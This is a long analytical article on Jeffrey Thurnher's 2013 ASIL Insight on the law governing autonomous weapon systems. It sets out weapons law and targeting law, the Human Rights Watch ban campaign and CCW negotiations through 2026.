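# Jeffrey S. Thurnher's ASIL Insight on the law that applies to autonomous weapon systems

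## The Insight, its author and the dispute it addressed

*The Law That Applies to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Jeffrey S. Thurnher, is a short legal explainer about weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. The American Society of International Law published it on 18 January 2013 in its series ASIL Insights (volume 17, issue 4), which gives the press, policy makers and the public concise background on developments in international law. The Society takes no position on the issues discussed in the series, so an Insight's authority comes only from its author and the sources in its endnotes.

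Thurnher was then a US Army major and Judge Advocate (a military lawyer) who taught in the International Law Department of the US Naval War College. According to a note at the end of the Insight, the opinions are his own and do not reflect an official position of the college, the Department of Defense or the government. The disclaimer matters more than usual because one of the two documents he compared came from his own employer.

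### Two documents of November 2012

Those documents appeared two days apart. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch published the first, *Losing Humanity*, on 19 November 2012. Its central claim was that fully autonomous weapons could not obey the laws of war, because those laws call for judgements that only people can make. A soldier must read intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and Human Rights Watch held that a robot could not do this. The group produced the fifty-page report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

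Human Rights Watch considered two engineering answers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check a planned attack against legal prohibitions, then weigh the expected civilian harm against the military need, and hold fire if the attack failed either check. Others hoped for "strong AI" that could reason as broadly as a human. Neither persuaded the group, because even a machine that reasoned as well as a person would lack compassion and an understanding of other people. The group also feared that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a robot's unlawful killings, and that leaders would go to war more readily if they risked no troops. It therefore asked states to ban the development, production and use of such weapons by treaty, before anyone had built one.

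The scope of the legal part of this argument depends on what the rules require. If a rule requires a result, such as reasonable accuracy in telling soldiers from civilians, then whether a machine can comply is an empirical question, and the answer may change as technology improves. If the rule requires a human to make the judgment, no technical improvement will allow a machine to comply. Human Rights Watch drew on both readings without quite separating them. Its summary states flatly that the robots "would be incapable" of meeting the legal standards, while its legal chapter offers an "initial evaluation" that they "would appear to be incapable".

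On 21 November the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which treated autonomy largely as a problem of engineering and command. Its aim, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists the following week, was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to "unintended engagements". That term covers force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, as well as civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The failures include coding errors, operator mistakes, jamming, decoys and enemy cyber attacks. To guard against them, the directive required an approval chain, legal reviews and safeguards such as anti-tampering mechanisms. It did not specifically call for fully autonomous weapons.

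Thurnher wrote that the Department had "seemingly reached a different conclusion" from Human Rights Watch about lawfulness. "Seemingly" is apt, because having an approval procedure implies that some weapon of this kind could be lawful but cannot show that any particular weapon would be. The two sides disagreed less about current practice than the titles of their documents suggest. Human Rights Watch noted that the Department had already said humans would keep control over lethal force for the foreseeable future. The group welcomed the statement but objected that a later government could drop it.

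### The law at issue

Both documents assume that the law of armed conflict governs these weapons, and Thurnher calls the point "incontrovertible". This body of law, also known as international humanitarian law, regulates how parties fight a war, regardless of who started it or why. Many of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

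The United States is the country most likely to build such weapons, but it never became a party to the Protocol, the main treaty on their use. A rule in the Protocol can still bind the United States if it is also part of customary law, the rules states follow in the belief that they are law. A treaty can write down a rule that already exists as custom, or a treaty rule can become custom later.

Whether a given article of the Protocol is customary law is often open to dispute, and Thurnher addresses this problem in endnote 13. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study listing the rules it considered customary. In a letter of November 2006, the legal adviser of the State Department and the general counsel of the Defense Department declined to accept some of its findings. Thurnher replies that the United States has nonetheless treated many of the Protocol's provisions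 as legal obligations in practice, and that, unless he states otherwise, it "appears to recognize" the ones he discusses as custom. His example is the ban on indiscriminate attack. The United States accepts a similar rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that does bind it.

This approach is reasonable, but it is an inference from American conduct and statements, for which Thurnher relies largely on a 2011 survey by George Cadwalader. The Insight does not establish whether the United States has formally accepted a particular rule as custom.

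### The argument in outline

Thurnher argues that a weapon must pass two tests before anyone may lawfully use it. Weapons law determines whether the weapon is unlawful in itself, and targeting law determines whether a particular use of it is unlawful. Under weapons law, a weapon must not be indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering. Thurnher finds that autonomy as such breaks neither rule, but a state must still carry out a legal review to confirm that a weapon complies before fielding it. Under targeting law, the attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and must take feasible precautions. Thurnher sees serious difficulties in meeting these requirements with autonomous weapons. The difficulties vary with the battlefield, and a state would have to solve them before using the weapon. He does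 not predict whether states will ban autonomous weapons or adopt them widely. He closes by advising international lawyers to keep legal arguments separate from those of policy, morality and ethics.

The advice is sound, and Human Rights Watch had already partly followed it by giving its legal case and what it called non-legal safeguards separate chapters. But legal and non-legal arguments are harder to separate than the Insight suggests. Part of the group's legal case rests on the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and reappears in Additional Protocol I. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". If it can make a weapon unlawful, as Human Rights Watch maintained, then moral opinion is evidence in a legal argument. The Insight does not discuss the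 clause.

### Thurnher's other writings, and the first response

Three months earlier, Thurnher had supported autonomous weapons more openly. *No One at the Controls* (2012), an article in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, argued that the law would permit "lethal autonomous robots" in the vast majority of circumstances, and that the United States should "fully commit itself" to the technology so that rivals would not overtake it. His reasons were that remotely piloted aircraft need large crews, that future battles may move too fast for human controllers, and that an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot.

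In his 2012 article, Thurnher also responded to an objection that the Insight leaves out, that no one would be accountable for a robot's mistakes. He replied that the law does not require a person to answer for every error on the battlefield, and that the state would bear responsibility, much as it does when a sophisticated mine malfunctions and injures a civilian. This answers the claim that a gap in personal accountability makes the weapon illegal, but it does less to address the worry that holding individuals responsible deters violations better than holding states responsible. Thurnher still wanted commanders to limit where and when they used such robots, keep the rules of engagement in the software up to date, and retain a human override.

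The Insight repeats much of this in a more measured tone, including the examples of underwater warfare and the Korean Demilitarized Zone as places where few civilians would be at risk. It drops the recommendation to build the weapons and gives more space to the open problems. The format may explain these changes as well as a shift in Thurnher's views would.

For its division of the law into weapons law and targeting law, the Insight cites a then forthcoming article by Michael Schmitt, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). Schmitt chaired Thurnher's department at the Naval War College. The two then wrote a full-length treatment, *Out of the Loop*, which opens by calling the Human Rights Watch report a "scathing critique". The Insight's framework thus came from one side of the debate. That doesn't make the division wrong, but it matters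 to a newcomer who might take the Insight for a neutral summary.

Thurnher later wrote about the wider balance between military necessity and humanity in Reeves and Thurnher (2013). He returned to autonomous weapons in Thurnher (2015), a chapter in *Targeting: The Challenges of Modern Warfare*, which the publisher put online in 2015 but dates 2016.

On 19 January 2013, within a day of the Insight's publication, the national security blog Lawfare carried *Readings*, a notice by Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University. Anderson (2013) called the Insight "short, crisp, and a useful guide", quoted its passages on weapons law at length and recommended Thurnher's 2012 article for more detail. Anderson had already joined the debate with an essay about robot soldiers, written with Matthew Waxman, which Thurnher's article had drawn on. On the opposing side, according to Human Rights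 Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, a coalition of civil society groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and the next month the UN expert Christof Heyns called for national moratoria.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

The Insight takes its definition from Directive 3000.09, which counts a weapon system as autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" with no more human input after someone has switched it on. A weapon meets this definition if nobody has to approve the individual target, even if a person switches it on and sets its task.

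Thurnher adds that the Department and Human Rights Watch agreed that no such system yet existed. Read literally, though, the definition seems to cover some that did, such as the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, which the US Navy first installed in 1980. Thurnher himself had written in 2012 that it could "autonomously find, track, and destroy" its targets. Human Rights Watch excluded the Phalanx by using the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's distinction between automatic machines, which carry out a programmed sequence in a structured setting, and autonomous ones, which operate in open and unstructured surroundings. The definition that Thurnher quotes does not require a weapon to operate in open surroundings. The claim that autonomous weapons did not exist in 2013 is therefore true only of the narrower class that Human Rights Watch called "fully autonomous", meaning weapons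 that can cope with open surroundings and that nobody effectively supervises.

The CCW's group of governmental experts gave a newer definition in its report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. Aurel Sari analysed the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

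Like the Department's 2012 definition, the experts' definition centers on selection and engagement without a human operator. It differs by requiring loss of life, listing identification as a separate function alongside selection, and describing a combination of parts rather than simply a weapon system. The experts' provisional text of November 2024 had referred to systems that "identify and/or select" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025).

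Sari questions the last of these most. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which would have excluded, for example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The group's chair maintained that the new phrase means the same thing. Sari doubts this because, in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the parts that work together may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new phrase might make a sensor part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could send data to one, and the sensor might then need its own legal review.

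### What armed forces have fielded since

Thurnher assumed that fully autonomous weapons were still years away. His first endnote cites P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) for an estimate that they would become the norm in about twenty years, which would be around 2029. Human Rights Watch cited some military and robotics experts who predicted that the technology itself could arrive within 20 to 30 years.

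The war in Ukraine has made the second forecast out of date. Dmytro Syzov's *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (2026), a Ukrainian-language account of a *New Scientist* article, describes a trial near Bakhmut some two years earlier. Drones flew into a set area, lost contact with their operators, and then searched for targets and attacked on their own. The developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described the trial, and the developers reported finding destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers in the area afterwards. Ukraine has not adopted the method widely. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a summary from January 2026, reports that many drones with AI across the war still rely on a person to designate the target, but some can attack soldiers without human input. Their makers concede that the weapons are brittle and often less precise than a skilled pilot.

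On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), experts believe these were the first deaths that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. But The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, and that its software, which had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks, chose what to hit only in the final stretch. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. Neither the 2012 definition nor that of 2026 settles whether software "selects a target" when it chooses an object at a place people have already chosen, and many borderline systems will raise the same question.

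Software that only advises people is not an autonomous weapon system under either definition, however heavily a targeting officer relies on it. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, gives the example of a vision program that points out notable objects to a human operator but cannot act on them. The word "autonomous" in an organisation's name can also cover more than such weapons. The US Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026, is to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment in general, Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operating capability, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare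 Command*.

The distinction between a weapon that advises its operator and one that acts autonomously is least clear when the operator has only a brief chance to veto. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was too limited to be effective, and cited an estimate that the operator of one American rocket-defence gun had half a second to overrule it. Thurnher was more favourable to the technology but shared the concern, warning in 2012 that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

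## Weapons law: when a weapon is unlawful in itself

Weapons law is the first of the two tests that Thurnher sets. No army may use a weapon that fails it, even against enemy soldiers. Schmitt uses a rifle and a biological weapon to illustrate how this differs from targeting law. A soldier who shoots a civilian with a rifle is using a lawful weapon unlawfully, whereas a biological weapon is unlawful even if all its victims are enemy troops.

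A weapon that violates weapons law may never be used, while targeting law can prohibit a particular attack without making the weapon itself unlawful. Anyone arguing that existing law already bans autonomous weapons as a class must therefore show that they violate weapons law.

### The charge against Human Rights Watch

Schmitt's main criticism of *Losing Humanity* was that Human Rights Watch used rules about the use of weapons, such as the duty to spare civilians, to conclude that the weapons themselves were unlawful. Schmitt cites the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, who wrote that indiscriminate use in one engagement does not make a weapon permanently unlawful, because other forces may use it lawfully elsewhere.

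Schmitt and Thurnher repeat the charge in "Out of the Loop" and build a broader argument on it. They accept that customary law would already forbid some conceivable autonomous weapons and severely restrict others, but they argue that the rest would be unlawful only when misused. They conclude that an outright ban is "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". They also consider a ban premature because no such weapon had moved beyond the design stage, and they argue that one might deprive armies of weapons that harm fewer civilians than human-operated ones do.

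The war in Ukraine has made the point about the drawing board out of date. The point about civilians may still hold, but in 2013 it was a conjecture, as Schmitt acknowledged. He wrote that nobody could yet conclude that autonomous systems would offer less harmful options, and that nobody could rule it out.

The best defence of Human Rights Watch starts from a point Schmitt concedes. He writes that an autonomous anti-personnel weapon designed for cities is indiscriminate in itself if it cannot tell civilians from combatants. An inability to distinguish is normally a problem for targeting law, but it becomes a defect in the weapon when its makers intend it for places where civilians live. Human Rights Watch was worried above all about "contemporary combat environments", where fighters often wear no uniform. If the group was right about the technology, its conclusion follows under weapons law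 for any weapon meant for such places, and it did not confuse weapons law with targeting law.

That answer supports only part of Human Rights Watch's case. It does not apply to autonomous weapons built for the open sea, so it cannot show that the whole class is unlawful. Nor does it help with proportionality, because whether civilian harm is excessive depends on the military gain expected from a given attack. Human Rights Watch could add that it was asking for a new treaty, and states are free to ban a weapon that existing law allows. Schmitt correctly observed that weapons unable to meet the legal standards would already be unlawful even without a treaty, but a treaty would still spare states from arguing over each new weapon.

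### Weapons that nobody can aim

Article 51(4)(b) of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks with a means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Thurnher's argument that autonomous weapons can satisfy this rule has three premises:

1. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if nobody can aim it at a specific military target, so that it is as likely to strike civilians as combatants.
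2. People can supply an autonomous weapon with data reliable and accurate enough to aim it at such a target.
3. Whether a human or a machine makes the final decision does not affect whether people can aim the weapon.

It follows that autonomy alone does not make a weapon indiscriminate by nature.

Most of the difficulty lies in the premise about data, which Thurnher states as a condition ("as long as it is possible"). He therefore shows what an autonomous weapon would need to pass the test, but not that any such weapon passes. For a guided missile, supplying data may mean entering coordinates. An autonomous weapon chooses its target after launch, using what its own sensors detect. Its makers can provide a library of tank images beforehand, but its software must match them to data the weapon collects in the field. Even with a perfect library, smoke or mud could lead the software to mistake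 a tractor for a tank. Whether people can aim such a weapon therefore depends on how the whole system performs in the conditions where an army means to use it.

Neither the article nor the Insight gives an error rate, so it is also unclear how reliable "sufficiently reliable" has to be. If a reviewer treated Thurnher's phrase about a weapon "as likely to strike civilians as combatants" as the threshold, some very inaccurate weapons would pass. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest in a footnote that the standard rises with technology, so many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today. If so, an autonomous weapon that passes now could fail in twenty years, once more accurate ones are common.

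"Out of the Loop" contains a stronger defence, which needs no premise about data. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, Iraq fired Scud missiles at cities, which was unlawful because they were too inaccurate to hit any particular military target there. But the Scud was not unlawful in itself, because Iraq could have fired it at troops in open desert, and did hit some very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher apply the same reasoning to a machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. An army could lawfully use it against a tank formation in remote desert, and a navy could launch it from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes, because there would be no civilians for it to mistake for soldiers.

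Under Schmitt and Thurnher's test, a weapon is unlawful in itself if, given its intended use, there are no circumstances in which an attacker could use it discriminately. A weapon intended for cities must therefore be able to distinguish civilians from lawful targets, but one intended for empty places need not if its users can confine it to them through its limited range or endurance or through programmed boundaries. They think it arguable that users must also be able to limit the time in which it operates, since few areas are always free of civilians.

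This argument is more convincing than the one in the Insight, and it refutes the claim that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate as a class. But it depends heavily on the weapon's intended use. If a state buys a system for use in the desert and then releases it in a town, Schmitt and Thurnher would call the operator a war criminal but still consider the weapon lawful. Their position is consistent, though it relies on states to be candid about where they expect to fight.

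Schmitt and Thurnher also argue that the technology is better than its critics suppose. Sensors can measure an object's shape, size and speed, identify its propulsion and material, and intercept its communications. These abilities help most in identifying tanks, ships and aircraft, and much less in identifying a man in ordinary clothes who may be a fighter. They fall back on a comparison with people for that harder problem. Pilots already attack aircraft beyond visual range without reading anyone's intentions, and nobody calls their missiles unlawful. People also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots made a close visual pass of two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones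 and shot them down.

These cases support the claim that the law may not hold an autonomous weapon to a higher standard than a human-operated one, but they are weak evidence that any autonomous weapon meets that standard. In the *Vincennes* case, the computers correctly reported an aircraft's altitude, which is far simpler than deciding whether the aircraft is hostile.

### Weapons whose effects nobody can limit

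Article 51(4)(c) of the Protocol contains a further ban on indiscriminate weapons, which the Insight does not mention. It covers weapons and tactics whose effects an attacker cannot limit "as required by this Protocol". Schmitt and Thurnher treat the ban as customary law and give the example of a contagion. An attacker may infect exactly the soldiers he meant to infect, but he cannot control where the disease spreads next. They also imagine an autonomous cyber weapon that searches for infrastructure shared by soldiers and civilians. If its malware were likely to spread into civilian networks and cause injury or physical damage there, the weapon would be unlawful in itself.

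On Schmitt and Thurnher's reading, an autonomous weapon whose behaviour nobody can fully predict would usually not fall under this ban. They take the article to concern weapons that strike their targets accurately and then have uncontrollable effects. A drone that selects the wrong truck has missed its target, which is a matter for Article 51(4)(b), and its explosion is no harder to contain than any other. Physical limits also matter, since a drone with a single warhead and half an hour of battery life can destroy only what lies within its reach.

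However, the treaty's wording allows a broader reading. It does not mention accuracy, and "as required by this Protocol" seems to demand more than a limit on the amount of damage, because the Protocol's limits exist to protect civilians. If engineers cannot tell a commander how a weapon will behave in a crowded street, the commander can limit its effects there only by keeping it away. Physical limits on damage also mean less for a large swarm whose members respond to one another, or for software that copies itself. Ordinary unpredictability in choosing targets probably falls under Article 51(4)(b), while Article 51(4)(c) becomes a serious obstacle when users cannot foresee how far the harm will spread.

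The same concern appears in the text that the CCW's governmental experts adopted in September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the text's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement to understand the system. People must be able to understand how it will be used and what effects to anticipate in different circumstances. A weapon that met this requirement would be unlikely to violate Article 51(4)(c), even on the broader reading.

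### Unnecessary suffering

Unlike the two bans on indiscriminate weapons, which protect civilians, Article 35(2) protects combatants. It prohibits weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", meaning harm that serves no military purpose. The rule is one of the oldest in weapons law. It appeared in the Hague regulations of 1899, and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had already condemned arms that needlessly aggravate the suffering of men already out of action.

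Thurnher's example is a warhead filled with glass, which is unlawful because it would needlessly complicate the treatment of the wounded. Suppose an army builds two drones with the same sensors and software, and both select the same enemy soldier without human input. One carries an ordinary explosive warhead with steel fragments and complies with Article 35(2). The other carries the glass warhead and does not. Because the violation comes from the warhead, the second drone would remain unlawful if a human pilot took over, but it would comply if the army replaced the glass with steel.

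Schmitt and Thurnher write that the article addresses a weapon's effect on the person it hits, not how the weapon engages a target. They accept that the glass-armed drone, platform and warhead together, would be unlawful in itself, but this is no reason to ban drones with other warheads. Schmitt points out that *Losing Humanity* does not mention the prohibition, perhaps because autonomy is unlikely to raise the issue. One hypothetical exception is a machine programmed to aim for the eyes when a shot at the body would serve as well, since its software would be the source of the needless injury. But a human marksman under the same orders would inflict the same wounds, so even here the fault lies in the instruction.

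### The Martens clause

Under these rules, autonomous weapons are lawful as a class, so opponents have turned to the Martens clause, which invokes humanity and public conscience where no treaty applies. Human Rights Watch argued that states should assess every new weapon under the clause, a view the International Committee of the Red Cross had already taken in its guide to legal reviews.

The argument is that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so treaties do not cover them, and humanity and public conscience therefore apply. Many people find it abhorrent that a machine should decide to kill a person. On this view, the weapons are unlawful if enough people share that feeling. Human Rights Watch wrote only that the weapons "might contravene" the clause.

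Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the clause, by its terms, applies only in the absence of treaty law. They regard it as a failsafe for gaps, not a principle that lawyers must consult in every case, and they think few gaps remain. Treaties already restrict incendiary weapons, cluster munitions and some mines, whatever platform carries them. The general rules of Additional Protocol I apply to every weapon, and customary law has grown greatly since 1899. They therefore consider it exceptionally unlikely that a new weapon could satisfy all these rules and still violate the clause.

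The disagreement is about what it means for a treaty to cover a case. If general rules such as Article 51(4) are enough, they cover every weapon anyone could invent, and the Martens Clause has almost no use. That reading fits poorly with the clause's history. The states that wrote those general rules into Additional Protocol I in 1977 put the clause into the same treaty. In a 1996 opinion that Schmitt and Thurnher themselves quote, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of addressing the "rapid evolution of military technology", which suggests that it can still apply to a new kind of weapon.

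Even if that is right, opponents of the weapons would have to show what public conscience dictates, and the clause provides no method for finding out. Government votes are one possible measure. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold 2026) cites a UN resolution, which 163 countries voted for on 29 October 2026, as evidence of broad support for international controls on AI weapons. But a government can support controls without believing that the weapons are already unlawful, and it may want a new treaty because it thinks existing law falls short. The clause is probably better as a reason for making new law than as proof that existing law forbids autonomous weapons.

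### A ban by treaty

States can ban a weapon outright, whether or not it breaks the general rules. The CCW, a framework convention with protocols on particular weapons, exists partly for this purpose. A 1980 protocol prohibits weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect, which would include the glass Thurnher mentions. Schmitt doubted in 2013 that states would do the same for autonomous weapons. He noted that they had hardly ever banned a weapon before anyone fielded it. The only recent exception was the 1995 protocol on permanently blinding lasers, and armies gave up little by accepting it because lasers that blind temporarily can usually do the same job.

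The CCW's group of governmental experts came closer than he expected. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work under its latest mandate, it adopted "a set of elements of an instrument", as Sari reports on EJIL: Talk!. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, described the agreement among nearly 130 countries as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text defines the weapons, affirms that humanitarian law applies to them, and requires control and human judgment so that their use complies with the law. It also includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life and provisions on responsibility and accountability.

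Before the adoption, In den Bosch said that the group understood its definition to depend on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for, and that it had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of that day's session. Schmitt and Thurnher, by contrast, judge a weapon's lawfulness by its intended use. The two approaches do not conflict, because one concerns definition and the other lawfulness, but a state could not escape the definition by declaring that it intended a weapon for some other role.

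The text is not binding and does not ban autonomous weapons as a class. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. It added that "must" refers only to duties each state already has, and that its agreement did not mean it accepted the provisions as customary law. Russia said the following week that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. Austria, which wanted a treaty, complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly complained of lost progress but judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

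The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) asked for rules that would go well beyond the general law. It wanted any future treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and to limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house would not qualify, even if soldiers had moved into it. The prohibition would combine a rule of weapons law, which covers how a weapon is designed, with a rule of targeting law, which covers how it is used.

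The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol to follow by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that a clear majority backed a binding protocol by that date. But the CCW decides by consensus, and the wording weakened during the final night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the states had settled on "elaborate" and dropped the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

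Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, but his account of that night gives specific objections only from Russia. There is little dispute about the outcome. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that the 128 states parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. They will now develop an instrument without having decided its legal force, and any one of them can block a decision to make it binding.

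Supporters of a ban could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single government could veto such a treaty, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States has not joined either the mine or the cluster munitions convention.

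## Targeting law: when the use of a lawful weapon is unlawful

As long as no treaty bans autonomous weapons, most legal limits on them come from targeting law's duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

### Distinction

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct their operations only against military objectives.

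Thurnher holds that an autonomous weapon system must "reasonably distinguish" military targets from civilians in the circumstances of the time, so the ability it needs varies with where and when an army uses it. A "considerably low level ability" may be enough underwater, in deserts, in the Korean Demilitarized Zone, or in intense fighting against declared hostile forces. In a city or a counterinsurgency the demands are "drastically higher", and even a system with the best sensors may not meet them.

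An invented example shows why the setting matters. Suppose a system engages 95% of the military contacts it detects and wrongly engages 2% of the civilian ones. It detects 100 contacts in a remote stretch of sea and 100 in a town.

| | Remote sea | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Military contacts | 99 | 5 |
| Civilian contacts | 1 | 95 |
| Expected engagements of military contacts | 94.05 | 4.75 |
| Expected engagements of civilian contacts | 0.02 | 1.9 |
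| Civilian share of all engagements | about 0.02% | about 29% |

The sensors and software are the same in both places. The town has so many civilians that even a small error rate produces many wrongful engagements, and so few soldiers that there are hardly any correct ones. To bring the town's figure down to 1%, engineers would have to cut wrongful engagements from 2% of civilian contacts to about 0.05%, a fortyfold reduction. This would probably be even harder in a real town, because clutter and poor sight lines would raise the error rate.

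The law sets no numerical threshold, so neither 0.02% nor 29% is lawful or unlawful in itself. The nearest thing to a threshold is Article 50(1), which requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. In *Means and Methods of the Future* (2015), Thurnher identifies doubt as one of the two aspects of targeting that autonomy affects most. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that doubt rules out an attack only if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. Even that standard is open to dispute. Thurnher's notes record an Israeli position that, for objects, only "significant" doubt counts.

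Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that programmers could quantify doubt. A small body, which might be a child's, would lower the probability that the target is a combatant, while firing a weapon would raise it. The system would hold fire once doubt passed a preset level, and commanders could accept more doubt on a "hot" battlefield. But the chance of error also depends on where the system is used. In the invented example, when the system classifies a contact as military, the chance that it is wrong is 0.02% at sea and 29% in the town, although the sensor reading may be identical. Software that uses only data about the contact will miss this difference, so somebody has to enter how many civilians to expect, and that estimate can go out of date.

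Nathan G. Wood, who studies military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, defends a position close to Thurnher's in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). He argues that the principle of distinction binds the people who attack, not their equipment. In a war between regular armies, much of the task of distinguishing targets is recognising objects such as tanks or radar stations. An anti-tank weapon may mistake heavy construction machinery for armoured vehicles, so the commander must find out whether any is nearby, as he would before an artillery strike.

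In a 2016 report that Wood quotes, Human Rights Watch wrote that autonomous weapons would face "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. Surrendering and wounded soldiers are among the hardest cases, because the law protects them even though they wear the enemy's uniform. Wood answers that Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so a machine only needs to recognise signals such as raised hands or a white flag. The article also protects wounded soldiers whom an attacker "should" recognise as out of action, and courts judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear far more than a pilot strafing it, so the law expects more of the infantryman.

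The answer about surrender is good, at least against the claim that the law requires insight into intentions. The answer about the wounded is weaker. A small drone hovering a few metres above a trench is in a position more like the infantryman's than the pilot's. If it cannot see that a man has lost his weapon and a leg, that is partly because its makers gave it poor sensors, and an army should not be able to reduce its legal duties by buying cheaper ones.

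Fighters without uniforms are harder for both soldiers and machines to identify. Wood proposes holding fire until a person takes a direct part in the fighting, which a machine could often detect from how that person uses a weapon. It would miss lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by mobile phone, and a cautious program would treat them as civilians. A machine can wait more easily than a soldier can because it has no life to protect. Thurnher's view therefore withstands the criticism, though holding fire makes the weapons less useful. The critics have shown that many systems cannot lawfully be used in crowded places, where Human Rights Watch most feared their use.

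### Proportionality

Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Whether the harm is excessive depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand. Schmitt and Thurnher write that an attacker who reasonably expected five civilian deaths but unforeseeably caused fifteen has not broken the rule, so long as five would not have been excessive.

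Applying the rule requires estimating both civilian harm and military advantage. Software could plausibly estimate the harm. American forces already use a procedure that estimates it from a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings, and the probability that civilians are inside. The result determines how senior the officer approving the strike must be, but that officer still has to decide whether the harm is excessive.

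Military advantage is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the course of the war. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a command post whose destruction would kill five civilians. Destroying it early in a conflict brings a greater advantage than destroying it once the enemy is in disarray. Likewise, destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings a greater advantage than destroying the same tank far from the front.

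Thurnher suggests that operators could regularly update the system's values for each kind of target, using "sliding scale-type mechanisms". They could also give it strict rules of engagement and limit the area and time in which it operates. "Out of the Loop" gives an example. People decide in advance how many civilian deaths the destruction of a tank could justify in heavy fighting, say one, and the system does not attack a tank if the expected toll is higher. If the fighting dies down and destroying a tank no longer justifies any civilian deaths, the commander lowers the limit or does not deploy the system.

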